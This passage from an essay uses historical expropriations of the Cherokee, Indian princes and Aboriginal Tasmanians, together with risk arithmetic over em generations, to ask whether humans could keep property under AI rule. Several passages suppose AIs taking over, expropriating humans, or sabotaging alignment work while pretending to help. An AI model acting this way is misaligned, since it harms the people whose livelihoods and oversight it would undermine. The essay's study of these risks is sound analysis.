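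The British did not always respect these rights. In the 1840s and 1850s, Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then the large state of Awadh, which he accused of misgovernment. Resentment of the annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857. Hyderabad and several other large states sided with the British, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties and rights. The British largely kept this promise for almost ninety years.

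This is good evidence for the precedent effect. Taking from some princes alarmed others, and the British changed their policy because of the trouble that followed. But the princes could raise soldiers and keep millions of subjects quiet, so the British needed them in a way that no AI would need the woman.

The princes' later history is closer to her situation. When the British left in 1947, Hyderabad's ruler refused to join India, and the Indian army invaded in September 1948. The ruler lost his state and soon afterwards his crown lands, but he kept a large private fortune and received a yearly allowance, so Assadi is only partly right that India expropriated the royal house in 1948. Many of his subjects fared far worse. An inquiry for the Indian government estimated that 27,000 to 40,000 people died in the violence around the invasion, most of them Muslims.

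India's 1950 constitution guaranteed allowances of this kind to the former princes. In 1970 the government tried to cancel them, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Parliament amended the constitution the following year and cancelled them anyway. By then the princes had no armies or territory, and India faced few consequences for breaking the promise. The princes' private property, which they held under the same law as other citizens, lasted better than the special promise.

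### The removal of the Cherokee

The Cherokee, whose homeland included part of Georgia, had treaties in which the United States guaranteed their territory. They and several neighbouring nations had already adopted many of the settlers' farming practices to survive, according to *African and Native American foodways and resilience*. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one.

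Assadi attributes this to President Thomas Jefferson's policy. Jefferson expected that Native Americans who switched from hunting to modern farming would need far less land, perhaps a tenth as much by Assadi's account, so settlers could have the rest. When Filan asked whether the government would buy this land or just take it, Assadi described a half-forced sale in return for ploughs and training. He thought the policy was economically rational, though not necessarily just.

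Even this milder policy would ruin the woman. If AIs took nine-tenths of her 100-unit estate, the remaining 10 units would bring in half a unit a year, and she needs 2. The Cherokee could make up for lost land by farming the rest more intensively, but she has no better technique to adopt.

In 1832 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty that exchanged all their eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of those who remained. Historians usually estimate that about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

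Assadi thinks removal damaged American interests. The nations further west learned that they could not trust the United States, which in his view made the later Indian Wars worse. He blames removal on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Most arguments about AI risk concern AIs that pursue their goals rationally, so he thinks we can learn little about such AIs from an irrational seizure. He suggests that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed its settlers. Filan pointed out that the United States would have struggled to police its own president.

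Removal was expensive. The Seminole of Florida fought it from 1835 to 1842, in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. But the land was valuable, and much of what the south-eastern nations lost became cotton country. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the federal government spent about $75 million on expelling the eastern nations and earned slightly more from selling their land.

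The damage to America's reputation is harder to measure. Native nations in the West kept signing treaties with the United States for another three decades, though often because they had little choice. The later wars also had more immediate causes, such as gold rushes, railways and settlers on their land.

Removal mostly benefited people who did not pay for it. A Georgian who won a farm in the lottery got the whole farm, while taxpayers all over the country shared the cost of the soldiers. Removal could therefore make sense for the people who pushed for it even if the country as a whole lost, just as robbery could make sense for a single AI even if AIs as a whole lost.

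### Plots meant to support a family

Fifty years later, Congress tried to turn Native Americans into individual landowners. Tribes held most reservation land in common, and many reformers thought private ownership would protect the land and make its owners live like white farmers. The historian Francis Paul Prucha, cited in E. A. Schwartz's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (NADP, 2023), held that reformers feared settlers would leave Native Americans with nothing without private ownership.

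The reformers had allies who wanted the land for themselves. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes a coalition of reformers, western politicians and land speculators. The economist Leonard Carlson compared two statistical models of how the government chose which reservations to divide. The model based on the benefits to settlers, speculators and merchants fitted the choices better than the one based on guardianship of the inhabitants.

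The result was the Dawes Act of 1887. It came close to creating a survival-securing right, because it set aside a limited plot for each owner and protected that plot by law. The act, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, granted 160 acres to the head of a family, 80 to a single adult or an orphan, and 40 to any other child. It doubled these amounts for land fit only for grazing and reduced all the plots in proportion if a reservation was too small.

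The federal government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time the owner could use the land, but any sale or contract involving it was void. After that, the owner or the owner's heirs would receive a fee patent, a document granting full ownership free of any debts.

The government could then buy whatever land was left over. On a reservation of a million acres, 1,000 families, each with two parents and three young children, would receive 280 acres each, leaving 720,000 acres as "surplus". The Act required the tribe's consent to the sale, but the government pressured many tribes, and in 1903 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land even in breach of a treaty. Settlers could take farms of up to 160 acres from the surplus. The Treasury held the purchase money at 3 per cent interest, and Congress decided how much to spend on the tribe's "education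 and civilization".

The original Act exempted the Cherokee and several other nations. In the 1890s Congress began to extend the policy to them, abolishing their tribal governments in the process. The Cherokee therefore lost much of the land they had received in exchange for their old homeland.

| | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Native land in 1887 | 138 |
| "Surplus" land opened to settlers | about 60 |
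| Plots lost after the restrictions on sale ended | about 27 |
| Native land in 1934 | 48 to 52 |

The two middle figures come from The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2024). Subtracting them from 138 million leaves 51 million, close to the 52 million in the encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act*. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* gives 48 million.

More than two-thirds of the loss was therefore surplus land, which never belonged to any individual Native owner. Officials decided how much land a family needed and treated the rest as spare. A right limited to subsistence invites the same reasoning. If AIs guaranteed the woman only the 2 units a year she needs, they could treat the other 3 units of her income as surplus.

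The Act was not the only cause of land loss. According to NADP, 47 reservations and similar units that the government had not yet divided by 1904 also lost more than 37 per cent of their land after 1887. Settlers and their representatives wanted the land however it was owned, which gives some support to the reformers' fear that tribal title would not have protected it.

### Why the plots did not provide a living

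Whether a 160-acre plot can support a family depends on where it is. Schwartz compared official farming statistics for 1887 and 1904. On 13 reservations, the plots took up less land than officials had classed as suitable for crops, and the inhabitants almost doubled the area they farmed and more than tripled their grain harvest. On 28 others, the plots covered about three times as much land as could grow crops. The farmed area on those reservations fell by more than a sixth and the grain harvest by almost half, although the number of cattle rose by half.

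The exact numbers are doubtful because some officials did not bother to collect new data, but the contrast still suggests that people farmed where it was profitable. Schwartz doubts that supporters of the Dawes Act cared much about farming. When asked at an 1886 conference of leading reformers whether the new owners would get seed and tools, Senator Henry Dawes said he did not know whether Congress would be so generous. Congress later often provided no more than $10 a person, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*.

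Owners who could not farm often leased their land to white farmers, usually for little money. By 1920, outsiders were leasing 17.6 million of the remaining 72.7 million acres. Inheritance then divided the income further. If an owner had four heirs and each of them had four, a 160-acre plot had to support 16 people, with 10 acres each.

Full ownership was another danger. In 1906 Congress allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust early for any owner he judged "competent and capable" (quoted in *Bordeaux v. Hunt*, U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, 1985). The owner then had full ownership and could sell or mortgage the land, but had to pay property tax on it. By 1934 about half of all plots had passed into full private ownership, according to *Property Rights, Land Use and Economic Development* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023).

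Many owners had not wanted a patent. In a 1925 statement that appears in the University of Virginia's *Land Sales*, a Comanche woman named Neda Laura Parker declared that she had never asked for one. McMillen (2025) describes how officials repeatedly told a woman called Tsomah and many others that they must accept patents. The owners then mortgaged their land to pay the taxes, fell behind on the mortgage and owed still more tax. In the end they sold the land to clear the debt, or the authorities sold it. In 1914 James Fast Horse, who lived on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, had predicted that land under these patents "would melt like snow".

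A plot that brought in $50 a year in rent but incurred $60 in tax would have ruined a family with no other income, even if nobody disputed their title. Other owners fell victim to fraud. Senator William King of Utah said in 1932 that the system had stripped Native Americans of their property "under the shadowy form of law".

For plots still in trust when it ended the policy in 1934, Congress extended the trust indefinitely, and many of these plots remain in Native hands. This supports Korinek and Stiglitz's idea of forbidding people to sell their land to AIs. But an owner who cannot sell land also cannot use it as security for a bank loan.

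Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots between 1974 and 2012. Owners with full title had built on or farmed their land substantially more than owners in the trust system. They roughly estimated that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. The woman might gladly forgo that value if she only needed her land to feed and house her, but she would be worse off if she had to borrow to make it productive.

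### What the policy cost

Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024) report in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* that by 1934 nearly two-thirds of Native Americans had lost their land or could not meet their basic needs. They used census records to estimate how many people the allotment policy killed. In one test they compared mothers who were the same age in 1910 but whose households had received plots of land when the mothers were different ages. Those who were 18 at the time had lost about 17 per cent more of their children than those who were 35. Missing records of earlier death rates make it hard to rule out other causes, but Hacker and Haines, in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, had found a similar difference between households with and without plots.

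Their other test is less convincing. They compared the number of people in each tribe and age group in 1900 and 1910, and found that these groups shrank by about a third more in tribes that received plots during the decade. Taken literally, this means the policy killed about a third of the people in those groups within ten years. Yet the census counted more Native Americans in 1910 than in 1900, about 266,000 compared with 237,000. Enumerators tried harder to find them in 1910, which explains part of the increase, but some of the missing people had probably moved to another category in the records.

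Taking the land did little visible harm to the stronger side. Settlers got cheap farms, and there is no sign that white owners felt less sure of their own land. Many held titles that depended on the sale of the surplus land. The government had taken the land through statutes, purchases, taxes and mortgages, which its other citizens accepted, and had applied special rules only to Native Americans. The precedent effect *q* in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

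### The destruction of Aboriginal Tasmanian society

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that served the takers' interests. In his account, rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire, although anthropologists dispute this. He says the British had no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with when they arrived.

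Filan asked why nobody from the mainland had sailed there, and Assadi did not know. Filan then asked what the case implied if the gap between AIs and people eventually became just as large. Assadi replied that by then, people and AIs would have lived under the same property law for a long time.

British settlement of Tasmania began in 1803. In theory the law protected Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects of the Crown, but it recognised no Aboriginal ownership of land. In the 1820s, settlers and their sheep spread over the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and the two sides began to kill each other. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but the men captured only two. The operation cost about £30,000, a large sum for a colony of some 24,000 people.

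Historians disagree about how many Aboriginal Tasmanians the colonists killed. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that they killed only about 120 and that disease caused most of the deaths. Lyndall Ryan, Henry Reynolds and others rejected this, partly because colonists had good reason not to report killings. Many recent estimates suggest that the fighting killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists. About 200 of an original Aboriginal population of several thousand went into exile on Flinders Island, and only 47 were left there when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

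Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible is too strong. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled round the island and persuaded most of the surviving groups to leave. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they were free people who had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. Reynolds takes this claim seriously. If there was an agreement, the British could bargain with the Tasmanians but had little reason to keep the agreement once the Tasmanians had stopped fighting.

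Assadi's claim about the takers' interests is better supported. The war was expensive, but the settlers got nearly all of the island's good pasture, and their own titles were no less secure afterwards. Some Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and thousands of people now trace their descent to them, many through women who lived with seal hunters on the islands to the north.

### Law, capability and usefulness

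Assadi would expect the weak to keep more when they share a legal system with the strong and when the gap in capability is small. The stationary bandit argument implies that they would keep more when the strong need them as workers, taxpayers or allies.

| | Shared legal system | Gap in capability | Usefulness to the stronger side | What the weaker side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European foragers | None known | Large in food per acre | Unknown | Land that farmers did not want, for a time |
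| Indian princes | Treaties, backed by the British army | Moderate | High until 1947 | Their thrones until the late 1940s, then private property |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | Treaties and a favourable court ruling | Small in farming, large in armed force | Low | Land in the West, until Congress divided it |
| Native owners under the Dawes Act | American property law, with special rules | Large in wealth and political power | Low | A little over a third of the land |
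| Aboriginal Tasmanians | British law, which recognised none of their land | Very large | Low | Almost nothing |

A shared legal system helped less than Assadi's argument suggests. The Cherokee won in court and still lost their land, and owners under the Dawes Act lost theirs through the legal system. Assadi could reply that neither group was a full member of that system. Most Cherokee could not vote in American elections, and Congress could change the rules for Native land without changing them for anyone else's. So even if the woman's title is in the same register as the AIs' titles, she still needs it to be hard for AIs to write separate rules for human owners.

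The size of the productivity gap explains Tasmania well but not the Cherokee, who lost their land in the East after they had become more like their neighbours. Usefulness to the stronger side explains these cases better. The Cherokee fought beside Jackson against a hostile group of Creeks in 1814, when the United States was also at war with Britain. Once that danger had passed, the country needed Native allies much less. The princes lost their thrones soon after the end of the empire that had needed them.

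The stronger side's goals also mattered. The British in India mostly wanted taxes, trade and soldiers, all of which required a living population. Settlers in America and Tasmania wanted the land and could farm it without the inhabitants. In a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants of China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing farmers would pay better. AIs that wanted land and energy and could do all the work themselves would resemble the settlers.

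Five cases cannot show how often the strong rob the weak. Assadi chose Mexico, India and the Mongols to show that conquerors often leave people their property, and someone who believed the opposite could choose Tasmania and the Cherokee. Peoples who disappeared completely may have left no record, so even a long list would probably make conquest look milder than it was. The features in the table also tend to occur together. Aboriginal Tasmanians had no recognised title, faced the largest gap and were of little use to the settlers, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most. The cases can still refute general claims, such as that conquerors always take everything or that legal title is enough to keep land.

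Unlike the woman, the losers could usually still feed themselves by working. Foragers could learn to farm, and the Cherokee built new farms in the West. Carlson found that many Native Americans who had sold their plots stayed nearby and relied on relatives and neighbours. The woman could rely on her relatives and neighbours only if they still owned enough to feed her, because their labour would be worth no more than hers.

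## Whether the rights would last: political power and accumulated risk

A right can be in force for years and then end, as the Indian princes' right to their allowances did. Suppose AIs at first respect the property rights of the woman with the house and shares, and courts enforce them. Her survival then depends on who later controls the courts and how many chances they have to change the rules.

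### Governments that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments respond to ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Workers produce the income that governments tax, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so people can put pressure on a government by striking or deserting as well as by voting. Once machines produce the wealth and staff the ministries, the army and the police, people can no longer apply that pressure by striking or deserting.

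People could lose political power without any AI seizing it. A ministry replaces its clerks because machines do the work better, and a country that insisted on human soldiers might lose its next war. Kulveit et al. expect people to lose influence over the economy and culture in much the same way, with each loss making the others worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) describes the end point as an effective state run by AI, in which people can no longer take part in government.

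This matters to the woman because the title to her property is a promise that the state will use force on her behalf. Tom Davidson, whose work on software explosions Assadi relied on, responded sceptically to the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the discussion that followed, he asked why owners would depend on the state more than they do now, when every title already depends on it. One reader answered that wages limit the harm of losing property. Someone who can still work does not starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might.

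Another comment was that even very bad governments have mostly not killed or starved a large share of their citizens, but only because the governments needed them. That explanation is reasonable, but being needed is not enough protection. The Soviet government let millions of peasants starve in 1932 and 1933 even though it depended on their grain.

### What oil states do for their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a version of this argument the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' work and taxes less than most governments do, so oil states offer a partial test of the argument.

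*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens get free schooling and hospital care, and pay no income tax on their wages. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in health, education and income since 1970. Venezuela did become desperately poor, but mostly after 2013, as its oil income collapsed and its government ran short of money. Its poverty is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a rich state can ignore its people.

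Equatorial Guinea fits the theory better. Oil made it one of Africa's richest countries per head within about a decade. The president's family spent lavishly, while about three-quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line, according to a 2006 survey.

Political scientists disagree about which pattern is more typical. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries as far back as 1800 and found that greater dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. But the woman could survive without democracy, as Saudi citizens do, if the government still made sure she could eat.

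Gulf rulers have reasons to provide for people whose labour they barely need. In early 2011, after crowds had overthrown the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, pay and benefits. He had reason to fear a revolt, and his soldiers and police had families among the people who might join one. AI police would remove much of that fear. The Gulf states therefore show that a government can still look after its citizens when it barely needs their labour, but not what would happen if it had no reason to look after them at all.

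These countries also show that rights do not depend only on how useful people are. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work, yet citizens have far stronger rights. Qatari citizens live as people in an AI economy might hope to, supported by workers who greatly outnumber them, but these citizens control the state, which can deport troublesome workers.

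*Position* concludes that governments should pass a token tax before they lose all incentive to help their citizens. The timing makes sense, because people can still bargain while others need their work. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the money, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. He made this cut even though Alaskans could vote, most of them could work, and the payment was extremely popular. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on yearly decisions by the legislature and governor.

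### Who would still have power

Davidson does not think people as a group would lose their economic power just because they stopped earning wages. They would still own capital, which AIs could invest for them. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AIs earned wages, copying the AIs might push those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

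He does expect power to become concentrated among relatively few people. He finds it hard to see how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as a future in which AIs do what their developers want and people lose power anyway.

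This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she is not one of those dozens. Her survival would depend on whether they chose to enforce her property rights. They would at least be human, and some might have relatives like her.

One of Davidson's readers doubted that even the dozens would be safe, because a leader might knowingly agree to let an AI take over in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power. Rivals who refused such bargains might fall behind, so they would feel pressure to accept them too.

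Another reader compared human owners to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings could spend the money, but Charles III cannot. Someone else objected that kings did not give up power peacefully. Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The later monarchs are still an encouraging case for survival, because they kept far more property than they needed to live on after losing nearly all their power. They also lived among people who shared their laws and could feel loyal to them.

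Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might correct them, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, and thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before it arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely. An early fight could leave people with better protection, but it could also go badly. Opposition is most effective while strikes still do economic damage, so people who wait until they are poor to organise may be too late.

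Jedlička also stresses that beliefs about a situation can change it, as when customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Property titles are vulnerable in the same way because they depend on what owners expect of each other. Lenders who thought AIs would stop recognising human titles in ten years would refuse the woman's house as security now. Fewer AIs would then have a claim on human property, so fewer would have a reason to defend it.

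Other replies put more trust in redistribution. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a scheme in which AIs would run companies that humans own. It suggests that governments redistribute the profits of automation, perhaps mainly to people who lose their jobs, and it relies on political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment. But those remedies require citizens to have influence, which Kulveit and his co-authors expect them to lose. Zvi similarly argues in *Dos Capital*, a blog post from January 2026, that proposals to tax capital assume a working human government whose taxes people and companies actually pay.

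### Losing the income and keeping the title

The woman could remain a registered shareholder but lose her income, most obviously through taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) starts from the fact that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so a fall in labour's share of income worsens the public deficit. Suppose a government takes 35 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of income from capital. When wages make up 60 of every 100 units of income, it collects 29 units. If wages fall to 20 and capital income rises to 80, it collects 23, and must raise the rate on capital to 27.5 per cent to collect 29 again.

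The woman can spare 3 of her 5 units a year. A wealth tax of 3 per cent would take all 3, as would an income tax of 60 per cent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or the income from it, can reduce inequality once AI does all essential work. They favour a basic income that rises with capital income. If the government shared the tax revenue equally, a small owner like her would probably get back more than she paid, because a few people own most capital. She would lose if it spent the money on something else.

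Growiec and colleagues also point out that it makes no difference to a country's people whether the gains from AI go to foreigners or to AIs that own themselves. In both cases, a government that cannot tax those gains can tax only domestic owners.

Inflation can do the same damage less visibly, as it did to German bondholders. If the woman's 5 units came from bonds that paid a fixed sum, and prices rose by 10 per cent a year, then after ten years she could no longer buy what she needed.

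New legal definitions could be worse, because they can remove all her income at once. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage, and with it their claim to citizens' benefits. A definition can also cause harm that nobody intended. Most American states treat shares as abandoned if the owner has had no contact with the company or broker for some years, often three, and the state may then sell them, though the owner can usually claim the proceeds. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would experience three years in about 26 hours, so if their law counted time as they experienced it, the woman could lose her shares after a weekend without contact.

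Managers could also dilute her holding by issuing new shares. If the company sells them at a fair price, she loses nothing, because the company receives money in exchange. But if AI managers gave themselves shares for nothing, her dividend would fall below 2 units once there were more than 2.5 times as many shares as before. She could sue, provided she noticed and the court understood what the managers had done.

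The last danger is that an owner loses her property through sales she agrees to. A comment under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* describes monkeys who live in a human economy and own index funds. Governments and companies tax their forest or bid enormous sums for it until even the monkeys with funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Every sale could be legal and even fairly priced at the time. Davidson's answer would be to give each owner an AI that invests for her. That would help a lot if the AI were loyal, but an owner who cannot understand the sale probably cannot check the AI's loyalty either.

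Now suppose the law promises to make up the difference whenever the woman's income falls below what she needs to live.

| Loss | Whether the floor would still keep her alive |
|---|---|
| Taxes | Yes, if the floor itself is free of tax |
| Inflation | Yes, if the floor follows the prices of what she has to buy |
| Dilution | Yes, because the promise does not depend on how many shares she has |
| Deals she cannot understand | Only if she cannot sell the floor or pledge it as security |
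| New legal definitions | No, if the definition decides who is entitled to the floor |

Indexing the payments to general prices would not be enough, since food and energy could become more expensive while most goods became cheaper. The ban on selling would also need to cover future payments, or a recipient could sign away ten years of them in a single contract. Even a well-designed income floor fails if the government stops paying it. The floor protects recipients from most ways of becoming poor under existing law, but gives them very little protection if control of lawmaking changes hands.

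### Half a per cent per generation

Even rulers who would almost never break such a promise may have many chances to do so. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* at Econlib, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so he put the chance of expropriation per human year at around 40 per cent.

He did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the risk is the same in every generation, and no generation's conduct affects the next, people keep their property through *n* generations with probability 0.995^*n*. The chance of losing it reaches 40 per cent when *n* is 102:

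1 − 0.995^102 ≈ 0.40.

At 25 years per generation, 102 generations take 2,550 years, which fits his "millennia". Ems that ran exactly a thousand times faster than humans would go through only 40 generations in a human year, and the yearly risk would be 18 per cent. The table uses Caplan's pace and shows how quickly smaller risks accumulate.

| Risk per em generation | Risk over one human year | Risk over forty human years |
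|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 34% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 4% |

If the woman has forty years to live and wants a 90 per cent chance of keeping her property throughout, the risk of losing it in each generation must be below about 1 in 39,000.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. Hanson had offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. He expected the em era to last only a year or two of human time, and said he could tell readers little about what might happen to humans after that.

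"Never mind 'guarantees'", Caplan wrote in his rejoinder at Econlib. His own argument implied that the ems would probably wipe people out one year into their era, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Hanson's earlier reply had explained how much he was claiming but had not addressed Caplan's calculation.

The rejoinder overstates the result, though. An outcome with a 40 per cent chance is not probable, and at Caplan's pace the risk passes one half only after about sixteen months. Caplan's argument also shifts from ems taking people's property to ems killing them. Ems might take half of what people own and leave most owners alive. But if Hanson's era lasted two years, the total risk would be 64 per cent, which is high enough to support Caplan's argument.

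Caplan assumed the figure of 0.5 per cent and gave no evidence for it. It amounts to one expropriation every 5,000 years on average. No human legal order has lasted that long, so by historical standards the figure was generous to Hanson. Yet em generations might differ less from one another than human generations do, because employers could keep making new copies from the same saved minds. Caplan thought that anyone who made ems would select them so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat, even in the long run. He made his calculation to challenge Hanson's picture, in which ems behave much like people.

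### If the risk does not stay the same

The calculation assumes that the danger is as great in the hundredth generation as in the first. Suppose instead that it halves with each generation. The first generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing people, the second 0.25 per cent, the third 0.125 per cent, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 1 per cent, so the chance that any generation ever robs people stays below 1 per cent, however many generations there are.

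More generally, let *p*ₖ be the chance that generation *k* takes people's property if no earlier generation has done so. The chance that people still have it after *n* generations is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) ≤ e^−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ).

If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and people are certain to lose their property eventually. If the sum is finite and no single generation is certain to rob them, they have a positive chance of keeping it forever.

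The property would therefore still be lost eventually if the risk fell too slowly. If the risk were 0.5 per cent in the first generation, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and a quarter of it in the fourth, and so on, the sum of these risks would grow without limit, though extremely slowly. At Caplan's pace, the total risk would be a little over 4 per cent after forty human years. The woman could be fairly confident of dying in her own house, even though her family would eventually lose it.

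A small permanent risk would undermine the more hopeful case. If the risk halved each generation but stopped falling at 0.01 per cent, the remaining risk alone would add up to roughly a one-in-three chance of loss over forty years.

The other assumption is that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. Much of our uncertainty may be about what kind of society the ems will build. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of a society that would never rob people, and a 5 per cent chance of one in which every generation has a 10 per cent chance of doing it. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5 per cent. But the total over 102 generations is only about 5 per cent, and it can never exceed 5 per cent however many generations follow. Each generation that passes without robbery is evidence that the ems have built the safer kind of society.

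This is probably the best answer Hanson could have given. For example, whether ems and humans share one legal system would probably be settled early and would affect every later generation. But the answer does not fully defend his position, because it is a lot to assume that a society would *never* rob people, and any remaining risk accumulates as before.

### What could lower or raise it

Under an entrenched constitution, the risk might fall over time, since more contracts come to depend on the constitution the longer it lasts. But Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that half of all national constitutions since 1789 could be expected to last no more than 19 years. Long waiting periods would also protect people less than they do now, because fast ems could do ten years of deliberation in less than four days.

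A constitution could instead measure its waiting periods in calendar time. If ems could change the rules on human property only once per calendar year, and had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so each time, the risk over forty years would be 18 per cent instead of near certainty. The ems would have to accept a law that moved very slowly by their standards, and they could break it in the meantime. Still, the limit would remove many of the lawful opportunities for Caplan's small risk to accumulate.

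Stable goals could reduce the risk further. Davidson suggests that AIs with roughly the right goals might help improve their successors' goals, and that those successors would be even better at this work. If each generation removed half of the remaining danger, the total risk would stay small, as in the halving example. But he thinks AIs could also start with goals so far from what people want that they make little progress, or sabotage the work while pretending to help. Copying goals faithfully helps the woman only if the original goals include respect for her property.

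A growing gap in capability would instead raise the risk. Later AIs might find human courts easier to bypass and human contracts less worth the trouble, and fewer of them would remember working alongside people. If the risk began at 0.5 per cent and grew by a hundredth of its value each generation, the chance of expropriation in the first human year would be about 59 per cent instead of 40. Growing wealth might offset some of this by making her estate less worth taking, unless she owned land that the AIs wanted.
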